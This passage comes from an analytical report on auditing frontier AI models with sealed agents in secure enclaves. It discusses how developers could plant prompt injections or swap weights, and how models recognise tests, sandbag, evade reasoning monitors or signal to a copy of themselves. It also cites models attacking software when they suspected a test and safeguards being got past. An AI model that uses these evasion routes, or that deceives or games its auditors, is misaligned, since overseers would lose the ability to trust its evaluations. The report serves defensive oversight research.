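Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them, and that supervising visitors takes staff time. Good access doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which isn't yet feasible.

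On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. If the companies keep these promises, the evaluators may not need an enclave for most purposes, because they could run an auditing agent on each company's own computers and read its transcripts. Anthropic caught all three saboteurs in a similar way.

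A sealed agent therefore makes most sense where the developer won't let human inspectors in, or where the overseer is a foreign government whose inspectors no company would accept. Until someone tests newer agents on sound models as well as flawed ones, an overseer using a sealed agent should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further and should not clear a model based on one clean report.

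## How the developer or the model under audit could mislead the agent

The success rates so far come from tests in which researchers gave the agent the right model and did not tamper with the evidence. In a real audit, the developer supplies the weights, the documents and many of the tools, and may badly want a clean report. The target model can also distort the result by behaving differently when it recognises a test.

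### Whether the agent has the right model

An attestation proves which code an enclave loaded, and that code can report a hash of the weights it received. This doesn't prove that customers use those weights. A developer that knew about the Kestrel preference could load a copy of the model saved before the training that caused it, and the agent would correctly report that it found nothing.

The developer could give the agent a different model from the one it released. To rule this out, the developer can publish a hash of each model's weights on release day, before it knows whether the model will be audited. The enclave later hashes the weights it receives and stops if the two hashes differ.

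Gloria Z warns that two very different models could still share a hash. If the scheme doesn't fully specify the order of the weights, perhaps to hide the architecture, a developer could rearrange the same weights into another model. If it checks the weights too early in loading, the developer could alter them after the check.

Compression causes a more ordinary problem, because a provider may serve a quantised copy of its model, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so has a different hash from the original. In the protocol by Schnabl, Beresford and colleagues, an enclave does the compression itself and publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes. The statement proves that one copy came from the other, but the two may still behave differently. The compressed copy they tested scored several points lower on general knowledge. An overseer should insist on auditing the copy that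 customers use, along with the developer's standing instructions to it, which a hash of the weights doesn't cover.

### Comparing the audited model with the live service

An overseer can test the developer's commitment by comparing the audited model's outputs with those of the live service. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the commercial services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Even an honest provider's outputs will not match the reference model's word for word, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Providers also choose their own randomness settings, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore treats a provider as honest if any legitimate combination of settings could explain its responses.

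An auditor with access to a model's weights can test whether the model produced a given response by feeding the response back through it and calculating how likely it was to produce each token. Outsiders can normally do this only for models with public weights, but an enclave would let them do it for a model whose weights are secret. The overseer could collect responses as an ordinary customer before the audit, load them with its other test material, and have the agent score them against the developer's weights.

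*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise audit queries and send them to the genuine model, while sending everyone else's to a cheaper one. The overseer's queries should therefore look like normal traffic. The provider could also use a substitute model for only a small share of requests. If that share were 2%, about two in a hundred responses would come from the substitute, and a small batch might contain none.

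*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the computation instead of the text. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks and, for each response, commits to hashes of the values that pass between them. The client later picks blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them and compares the results with the provider's records, allowing for rounding. The enclave doesn't need to hold the whole model, so an ordinary processor is enough. If a provider answered 1% of requests with an entirely different model, checking one block from each of 300 random responses would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Zero-knowledge proofs would give stronger evidence, but Jin and colleagues cite up to 15 minutes of extra work per token for a 13-billion-parameter model.

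None of these checks can find a model that the developer never declares. Gloria Z points out that a host can start a second virtual machine beside the attested one, with a different model or no monitoring, and neither machine can see the other. She divides the problem into whether declarations are accurate, whether the declared work follows the agreed policy, and whether the declarations are complete. Recomputation helps with the first two. Completeness requires accounting for the chips themselves, for example by setting a calculation that a chip can finish in time only if the declared weights are already in its memory. By her rough estimate, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could secretly perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in about 100 days. An audit of one model can't rule out such hidden work, so its finding should name the hash it applies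 to and make no claim about the developer's other models.

### Text planted for the agent

An auditing agent reads training data, logs, source code and the target's replies. Any of these could contain text meant to mislead the agent, such as a note claiming that a reviewer has already cleared a topic. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text and has to tell them apart.

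The attack is much easier to prepare against an open-weight auditor, because the developer can download the same model, test thousands of drafts on its own computers, and plant only the one that works reliably. The monitor in *Auditor in a box* is an open-source model, so the party it monitors could do this. Against a closed auditor, the developer would have far fewer chances to practise and might never learn whether an attempt had worked.

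The best agents became much harder to fool during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79% success rate in resisting indirect injections from the company's automated attacker, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also trains its models against this kind of attacker, so the result may overstate Astra's resistance. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested the models with 1,810 attacks hidden in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported in July that, in its safety tests of Claude Opus 5 as an agent, the model improved most at resisting injections.

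These rates are low for an assistant reading a few web pages, but an auditing agent may read thousands of documents that its opponent has prepared. If each of 500 planted passages had the 0.21% chance of success that OpenAI's figure implies, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. The tests also measured fairly dramatic failures, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. A developer that wanted a clean report would only need to make the agent neglect one subject, which might be easier and would be harder to notice.

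The overseer can make rehearsal less useful by keeping the agent's brief secret, since a passage that fools the bare model may fail once the model has different instructions. The scaffold can also have one copy of the agent read the developer's documents and send only fixed-form answers, such as a date or a count, to a second copy that draws conclusions without seeing the documents. The first copy could still be fooled into sending a wrong count, but it couldn't pass on a persuasive argument. The safest findings come from experiments on the target. In the Kestrel case, a short program can count how often each vendor comes first in 400 answers, and a note in a training document can't change those counts.

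The agent could also search for passages addressed to it and report them, and the contract could make planting one a breach. But developers train their models to resist injections, so their training data may legitimately contain many of them. A passage that mentions the audit or its subject would be much better evidence of cheating than a generic one.

### A target that recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The scores partly reflect a cue unrelated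 to testing, because the 12 models rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models.

A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily act on it, and researchers disagree about how often models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which steering a model's sense of being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour, and another in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect on open-weight models. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8 but called the trend worth watching.

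Testers used to look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it knew it was being tested, but this has become less reliable. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of tests the model mentioned unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an auditor reading only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining.

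GPT-6 Astra mentions being tested much more often. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such mentions in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to give an alignment verdict on a frontier model for the same reason.

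More realistic tests help keep a model from recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra write a new final turn for each, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these, far below Apollo's rates. Astra also received 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% fewer in the cases where neither model had mentioned a test. So Astra probably doesn't behave better only because it thinks it is being tested, though unspoken awareness could still account for some of the difference. A sealed agent could run the same test on the developer's real customer conversations.

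Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra attacked outside software projects in some of the UK institute's simulated cybersecurity tasks, and its reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be fake. The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges a setting to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

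### Looking inside a target that recognises the test

White-box tools can reveal awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that activations suggested unexpressed awareness in 6.5% of conversational turns, while the output mentioned a test in only about 1.1%. On those figures, reading the text alone would miss roughly six of every seven turns with clear signs of awareness.

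It is hard to know whether such readings are correct, because nobody has a reliable record of when a model really recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues built one. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents describing models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. Then they trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign then served as the answer key for three kinds of tool:

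- linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations;
- the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce;
- activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations.

The best version of each tool reached a median of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively across four datasets, on the same scale where 0.5 is guessing. On one of the four, none did clearly better than chance. The experiment covers only one model, which signalled that it was being tested on nearly every multiple-choice exam question but rarely did so on harmful requests, so it may be weak evidence of how a frontier model recognises a safety audit. Still, Donnelly and colleagues regard this as an easy case because the cues were so obvious.

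An agent can also use these tools to suppress the target's internal pattern associated with being tested and check whether the target then behaves worse. Anthropic's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that doing this to Opus 4.6 modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. Anthropic saw two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by asking itself whether it is being tested. If nothing changes, that isn't strong evidence either, because the agent may have picked the wrong pattern. When Donnelly and colleagues steered their model towards believing it was in real use, its signals on one exam benchmark fell only from 99.7% to 90.6%. Telling the model that this was not an evaluation cut them to 0.1%, but that model had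 learned about evaluations from invented documents, and a frontier model might not believe the statement.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder still to catch, because a deliberate mistake looks like any other. OpenAI found that when instructed to sandbag, Astra could do so without alerting monitors built to catch it. Because OpenAI had asked for the sandbagging, this test measures Astra's ability to sandbag rather than its inclination to. In another test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it evade the monitor. OpenAI wants auditing methods that don't depend on a model's written reasoning, such as brief fine-tuning on correct answers.

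### Evidence that the developer selected

Even when every document is genuine, the developer can mislead the agent by choosing which ones to load. How much the agent should learn from them depends on how likely the developer would have been to show the same material if the model were flawed:

odds of a flaw after seeing it = odds before × P(shown | flaw) / P(shown | no flaw)

Any large developer could find a thousand harmless logs whether or not its model had a hidden objective, so the logs should hardly change the agent's opinion. A document that hurts the developer's case still counts as evidence, since the developer had no reason to invent it. A refusal to supply something is weaker evidence, because the developer may be protecting a trade secret.

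The agent learns much more if it chooses which logs to inspect. The developer could commit to all its logs as they accumulate, using a tree of hashes that would later let it prove that any single record was included. Gloria Z describes a similar scheme for checking a data centre's traffic. The agent would then pick records at random. If one log in a thousand revealed the problem, a sample of 5,000 would have a 99.3% chance of including one, though the agent would still have to recognise it. The agent could not sample anything the developer never logged.

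The agent needs the same caution with tools the developer supplies. A sparse autoencoder trained to leave out one concept would give the agent a misleading view of the target's activations. The agent could check for this by measuring how much of each activation the autoencoder fails to reproduce, especially on prompts where the target behaves oddly, or by training its own small autoencoder.

The agent can rely most on its own measurements of the weights. If the hash matches the developer's earlier commitment, the agent can state that this model recommended Kestrel in 68% of a given set of answers, whatever else the developer chose to load. It can't infer from documents the developer selected that nobody deliberately trained in the preference, or from good behaviour in obvious tests that the model behaves well elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit protocol, TRACE,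 that limits its claim to the conditions the test supports instead of giving a general score. A sealed agent's clean report would need similar limits, including a list of what the developer withheld.

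## Which AI model should do the auditing

The parties have to agree on which language model to run inside the auditing agent's scaffold. For the audit of the one-trillion-parameter target, they could use the developer's strongest model, a rival company's, the overseer's, or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They could also run several models as a panel.

The auditing model should investigate well, have no stake in the result, and be open to examination by both sides. It also helps if its weights aren't secret, because otherwise the enclave has to protect them too. No candidate does well on all four criteria. The evidence for choosing among them is mostly indirect, since it comes from general tests, cyberattack exercises and grading short texts rather than from audits.

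### The developer's own strongest model

The developer's own model is the easiest auditor to arrange, because no third company has to put its secrets in the enclave. If the developer is a leading laboratory, its model may also be the most capable one available. Anthropic's auditing agents already run on its own Claude models. They uncovered the hidden objective and helped a person catch the three saboteurs.

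In those tests, though, researchers had put the flaw only in the target. A flaw from ordinary training could be in both models. If the target learned to favour Kestrel from marketing text in the developer's training data, a sister model trained on the same text may also judge Kestrel the sensible choice for a hospital and find nothing to investigate. The developer could also train the auditor to overlook a subject, and the overseer would have no good way to find out.

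Language models may judge text like their own more leniently. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a 2024 study that measured GPT-4's bias towards its own text at 0.520, where zero means no bias. This is weak evidence about audits, because GPT-4 is now old and the study tested it as a judge of text rather than as an investigator.

A target with a hidden objective might cooperate with an auditor that is a copy of itself, for example by hiding a signal in ordinary-looking text. Researchers who use one model to monitor another have tried paraphrasing the text before the monitor reads it, which destroys signals that depend on exact wording. An auditor could read paraphrased answers too, but it would lose evidence when the wording was the clue. The same researchers have also used a weaker model that they trust more as the monitor, giving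 up some ability to gain independence.

### Grading independence

Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not, based on money and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander think this is too crude when the auditor is an AI system, because an auditor with no financial tie to the developer may still run on the developer's model. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor (*P*) | What the auditor shares with the target (*S*) | What the evidence can withstand (*E*) |
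|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | Nothing, because it is the system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Changes by the agent, but not by the provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the developer pays | At most a cloud provider | Tampering after someone has signed and published the record |
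| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No trained component, and ordinary programs recheck the main results | Fabrication before signing, because an enclave produced the record |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three:

*g* = min(*P*, *S*, *E*)

The reasoning is that an adversary needs to defeat only one safeguard. If either side withholds its model's origins, the middle grade can't exceed 1.

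In the invented audit, the overseer appoints the auditor and an enclave produces the evidence, so *P* and *E* are both 3. If the agent runs on the developer's model, *S* is 0, and so is the overall grade. An unrelated model would raise *S* to 2 only if the agent also used its own tools. If it read the target through the developer's interface and sparse autoencoder, *S* would probably be 1. The overseer could improve on this by bringing its own tools and having short programs recount the main results, as in the Kestrel comparisons.

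Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimated the chance that an AI auditor would catch a flaw that the target's own checks missed, at 10%, 29%, 51% and 86% for *S* grades 0 to 3. When they added assumptions about how often auditors report what they find, they calculated that an outside firm using the developer's model family would do far worse than the developer's own staff using an unrelated model. In the worst case, the firm would catch 8.9% of flaws and the staff 51.6%.

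These figures follow from assumed values, such as an auditor from the same family sharing 90% of its misses with the target, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against treating them as detection rates for any real system. Taiko Toeda, of the Tokyo firm MOBIUS, has rerun the calculation from their public code. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an unpublished draft of his replication, dated 5 October 2026, which corrects some of their conclusions about panels but tests only the arithmetic, not any actual auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander have proposed an experiment that would plant flaws in agents and measure how often related and unrelated auditors miss them.

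### A rival's model

A rival's best model could be as capable as the developer's, and it would not share the developer's private training data. But the rival might profit if the target failed. The rival would not see the audit, and the enclave would wipe the agent's memory, so the danger is what the rival might have trained the model to do beforehand. Neither the developer nor the overseer could inspect the weights for such training.

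The rival would also be risking its own secrets, because its most valuable model would run in an enclave beside a competitor's. If the developer hosted the machine, the physical attacks that threaten the overseer's test questions would threaten the rival's weights too. A neutral host would remove most of this risk, but the rival would still need a reason to take part.

Safeguards on commercial models may also block the work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack logs with frontier models through commercial services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the requests contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model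 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and any stolen credentials in-house. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) gives the same account, but its source is Hugging Face.

An auditor looking for a concealed ability to write malware would handle similar material. The blocks came from safeguards around commercial services, and a provider could supply a version without those safeguards for use in an enclave. That version would be more dangerous if it leaked, so the enclave's security would matter more to the provider. An overseer should at least find out before the audit which tests the auditing model refuses to run. Otherwise it could skip a whole subject, and its report might still show no problems.

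### An open-weight model

An open-weight model's weights are public, so the enclave doesn't have to keep them secret. Either side can test the model beforehand and confirm from its hash that the same model is running in the enclave. Its owner can't change or withdraw it, so an overseer could repeat the audit a year later with an identical auditor.

Using an open-weight model as the auditor means giving up some ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

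Four months may not matter much to an audit. On the same index, Claude Haiku 4.5, the auditor in AuditBench, scores 143.1, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. So the best open models are probably at least as capable as the agent that produced AuditBench's success rates, though nobody has shown that models with higher scores on this index are better auditors.

The gap looks wider on cyberattack tasks, which resemble an audit in that the agent has to find a weakness nobody has pointed out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude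 Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

An investigation of several hundred turns is more like the long exercises, so the larger gap may be the better guide for audits. AISI considers the long exercises weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

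Later tests gave similar results. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a joint British and American evaluation found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

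Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so refusals would be less of a problem than with a commercial service. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid about $6 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15 for Opus 4.6, at advertised prices. Inside an enclave the parties pay for GPUs instead, but if the saving carried over, the same budget would buy about 2.5 times as many runs.

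If a model's weights are published, the overseer can examine it, but the developer can also rehearse against it, as the previous section described. The weights also don't show what the model's maker trained into it. The strongest open models in these tests come from Chinese companies. An American developer might not accept one of them in a sensitive audit, and a Chinese developer would have similar doubts about an American model.

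### A closed model that only the overseer trusts

An overseer could use an auditing model that it owns. Few regulators could afford to train a frontier model from scratch, so they would more likely take an open-weight model and train it further in private. The new model would probably be only slightly better than the original, but the developer being audited could no longer practise its attacks on the exact model it would face. Some attacks that worked on the original might still succeed.

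The developer would then face an auditor it couldn't inspect, and it has reason to fear leaks and false accusations. The overseer mainly fears that the auditor will miss or conceal a flaw, and using a model that only the overseer trusts addresses that fear. Other parts of the arrangement can protect the developer. The egress gate limits leaks, and the developer can challenge an accusation by having the enclave repeat the measurement behind it.

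These protections are incomplete. An overseer that secretly wants to know whether the developer uses a certain training technique could train its auditor to report a clean result if the technique is absent and to accuse the developer of something illegal if it is present. The accusation would fail on appeal, but the overseer would already have its answer. Most companies might accept a leak of one yes-or-no answer in exchange for an audit, but a government that needed one specific fact about a rival's military model might value that answer highly.

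If only the developer trusts the auditor, the overseer has no comparable protection. An egress gate can't reveal a flaw that the auditor left out of its report, and an appeal can only dispute claims the auditor made. If one side has to accept a closed model it can't inspect, that side should be the developer.

### What a panel adds

Several auditors together ought to make fewer mistakes than one. Suppose five auditors each judge a claim about the target, such as whether it favours Kestrel, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

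10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or under 1%. The panel would be almost twelve times as reliable as one auditor.

AI models' errors are not independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

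The average correlation ρ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, the answer is about 2.2. Adding more would never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies made their errors only slightly less alike. The errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for two models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found the same result when the models picked the better of two answers and the correct choice was known. It is unknown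 whether this holds for long investigations.

If the five auditors' errors had a correlation of 0.39, that figure alone wouldn't determine how often the majority is wrong, a point Toeda makes about Ghanem and Al-Bander's panel figures. The chance of a wrong majority also depends on how the errors overlap. For example, some claims might fool every auditor, while errors on the rest are independent. If each auditor is wrong on 10% of claims overall, about 4.2% of claims would have to fool everyone, and each auditor would be wrong on 6.1% of the others. The majority would then be wrong on 4.4% of claims. If claims instead vary smoothly from easy to hard, the same error rate and correlation give a wrong majority on 7.4% of claims. Both rates are lower than a single auditor's 10%, but more than four times the 0.9% expected if errors were independent.

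Majority voting can also lower the chance of finding a hidden flaw. If each of five independent auditors finds a flaw 42% of the time, as Anthropic's pooled runs did, at least three of them will find it only 35% of the time. The chance that at least one finds it is 93%, or between 65% and 73% if their misses are as correlated as in Kohli. But acting on any single alarm also increases false alarms. Five independent auditors that each wrongly flag 5% of sound models would together flag 23%.

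A vote is still useful for deciding what leaves the enclave. In one proposal, five auditing firms in five countries would each supply a model, and the gate would release only what at least three models approved. The models could stay closed, because a secret message would get out only if three of them cooperated. If two rival blocs supplied two models each and a neutral country supplied the fifth, neither bloc could release or stop a finding on its own.

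Five agents would word their findings differently, so they would have to vote yes or no on a fixed statement. To combine voting with the search for flaws, each agent could investigate alone and turn any suspicion into a test for the other four to run. An unusual discovery by one agent would then survive, as Kestrel did when it appeared in one report out of 20, and the panel would vote on the test's result instead of the agent's opinion. This division of work suits AuditBench's agents, which could check a hypothesis far more easily than think of the right one.

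A model's country of origin may be a poor guide to its independence. A company can train its model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation, and the copy may inherit the original's blind spots. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. All five agents would also see the target through the same interface, so a fault in it would mislead them all. If each auditor were as large as the target, running all five at once would also take 125 H100 GPUs in addition to the target's 25. The enclave could use fewer GPUs by running them one after another, which would also stop them from exchanging messages.

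### Choosing for a particular audit

| Candidate | Ability | Independence from the developer | Who can examine it | Secrecy of its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's strongest model | Highest, if the developer leads the field | Very low | The developer | No new problem |
| Rival's model | High, but it may refuse some tests | Separate training, but a commercial interest | The rival | The rival must trust the enclave |
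| Overseer's own model | Probably close to the best open model | High, though the model may favour the overseer | The overseer | The enclave must hide it from the developer |
| Open-weight model | About four to seven months behind | High, unless its maker distilled the developer's model | Everyone, including a developer who wants to rehearse | Nothing to hide |
| Panel of five | Near that of its best member, on Kohli's evidence | Better than one model, but worth perhaps two votes | Depends on its members | Up to five owners to satisfy |

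The most capable auditors are usually closed models from companies with an interest in the result, while the models that anyone can inspect are less capable and easier to prepare for. How much capability an overseer should give up to use an inspectable model depends on the flaw it is looking for. A weaker auditor may be good enough to find an odd preference that shows up in ordinary conversation, but an auditor that is months behind may have little chance against a target that hides an ability or recognises when it is being tested.

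A company and its own regulator could sensibly use a closed model from a third company with no competing product, provided a neutral firm hosts the enclave. Rival states would probably have to start with an open-weight model that both have studied, or a panel of models to which both contribute.

The parties could also divide the work between two models. A strong closed model would search for flaws and be allowed to pass on only proposed tests, in a fixed form. An open-weight model that both sides had examined would then run the tests and draft the finding, so nothing the closed model wrote would leave the enclave. The closed model could still send a signal through its choice of tests, or omit tests that would reveal a flaw it had found. To guard against such omissions, the overseer could have a second closed model, from a company with opposite interests, search the same target.

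## How both sides come to accept the auditor

Whichever model does the auditing, at least one side will have doubts about it. The overseer worries that someone has rigged the auditor to find nothing, and the developer worries that it will leak secrets or accuse a sound model. The overseer's worry is harder to settle because the egress gate and the right to appeal protect only the developer.

| Component | What the overseer needs from it | What the developer needs from it | How either side can check |
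|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Attestations that nobody can forge | Memory that the operator can't read | Hardly at all, because both rely on the vendor's keys and closed firmware |
| Operator of the machine | No tampering that would fake the audit | No tampering that would expose the weights | Guards, seals and a neutral host |
| Auditor's weights | A real search and an honest report | No false accusations or coded messages | Tests on models with known answers |
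| Scaffold | Enough tools, time and freedom to find a flaw | No tests outside the agreed subject | Reading the source code |
| Egress gate | Unwelcome findings pass through unchanged | Everything else stays inside | Reading the source code, if it is short |

Engineers on both sides can read the scaffold and the gate, which are ordinary programs. Nobody can read the auditor's weights that way, so both sides have to judge the auditor mainly by its behaviour.

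### Agreeing on what will run

The auditor-in-a-box design of 2026 includes a procedure for two parties who distrust each other. They write a plan as a diagram of inputs, steps and outputs. Each step is either a short Python program or a prompt for a named open-weight model. Both parties sign the whole diagram and every step in it. They then encrypt their private data so that only the enclave can read it, and the enclave runs the plan and releases the agreed outputs.

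In the designers' example, an AI company wants to monitor a customer's chats, and the customer wants to be sure that the company looks only for what its published policy covers. A model compares the company's search prompt with the policy and answers VALID or INVALID. The search runs on the chats only if the prompt is valid. The last steps scan the results for personal details, withhold results about very small groups, and check the rest against the policy. An output filter made of ordinary code can limit the release to a single bit, whatever the earlier models have done. The prototype runs example plans from start to finish in a real enclave.

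A signed plan suits a question someone has already thought of. Nobody could have written one for the Kestrel case, because the overseer initially had no reason to suspect that vendor. The designers leave the search for new questions to people. An evaluator with access to the company's data and code works out which questions matter and turns each one into a plan that releases perhaps one bit a week. The evaluator also returns periodically to check that the plans still connect to the live systems and to look for new questions. This works if the developer will admit the evaluator, but sealed agents are mainly useful when the developer refuses to do so.

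When nobody knows the steps in advance, the parties can sign the limits on them instead. A search warrant works in a similar way, since it names the building and the things sought but leaves the officers to decide which drawer to open first. For the one-trillion-parameter model, the parties could sign:

- the question, and any subjects the agent must leave alone;
- the agent's weights, prompts and control code;
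- the tools it may use, and how far it may retrain a copy of the target;
- the GPUs, time and number of parallel runs;
- the form of the finding.

They could also sign templates for the tests that support a finding. One template might put the same request to the target as two kinds of user, several hundred times each, and count how often each option comes first. The agent would fill in the blanks, and the enclave would check that the completed test fits the template before running it. The Kestrel test would have fitted such a template. An unusual flaw might not fit any template, so the overseer would want the agent to be able to report at least that it had found something the templates didn't cover.

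The overseer may also want to hide part of the brief, because a developer that knows the agent's opening prompts can prepare for them. One compromise, suggested by the monitoring example, is for the overseer to load its secret prompts straight into the enclave, where a model would check that they stay within the signed subjects. The developer would know the scope of the questions without seeing them. An overseer could still word a prompt to get past the checking model, so the developer would also rely on the gate.

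*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. A developer that bargains hard over every limit could remove that freedom and make the audit unlikely to find anything. The overseer should therefore test the agent under the final limits, not the looser original ones.

### Building and signing the software

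If the build is reproducible, each side can compile the agreed source code itself and confirm that the enclave will run the same program. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard reproducible builds are. Timestamps, file order and signatures made during the build can all change the output, and everything the program depends on has to be reproducible too. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image.

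Their alternative is to compile the program inside an enclave.

1. An open-source machine image starts up in the enclave.
2. It downloads the source code and records a hash of it before running any of it.
3. It compiles the program in a sandbox, so that a malicious build script can't alter the record.
4. The hardware signs a statement linking the machine image, the source code and the finished program, and the statement goes into a public log.

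This added 42 seconds to the start of a build and made the build about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a hardened sandbox. The prototype compiled Clang, a large and complicated compiler, without changes to Clang's code. The method also works for private code. If the overseer didn't want to publish its scaffold, a neutral reviewer could read it, and the developer could then confirm that the enclave was running the version the reviewer had approved.

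Anyone who doubts a reproducible build can check it by repeating it. An attestable build requires trust in the chip vendor, and an attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge the records of both the build and the audit. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build in enclaves from several vendors and comparing the results. This check would be sound as long as at least one vendor was trustworthy. It would help a company and its regulator, but it would help rival states much less because Intel and AMD are both American. Those states would do better to keep the scaffold and the gate small enough for each of them to rebuild at home.

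Once both sides have the same program, each signs the program's fingerprint and sets its own key service to accept only that fingerprint. After that, neither side can change the agent, including its prompts and settings, without the other's approval.

### Testing the auditor first

A fingerprint identifies the auditor but doesn't show how well it audits. The parties can test this by running it on some models with planted flaws and others known to be clean.

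Suppose the auditor wrongly accuses a fraction *p* of clean models. The chance that it clears *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect score is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

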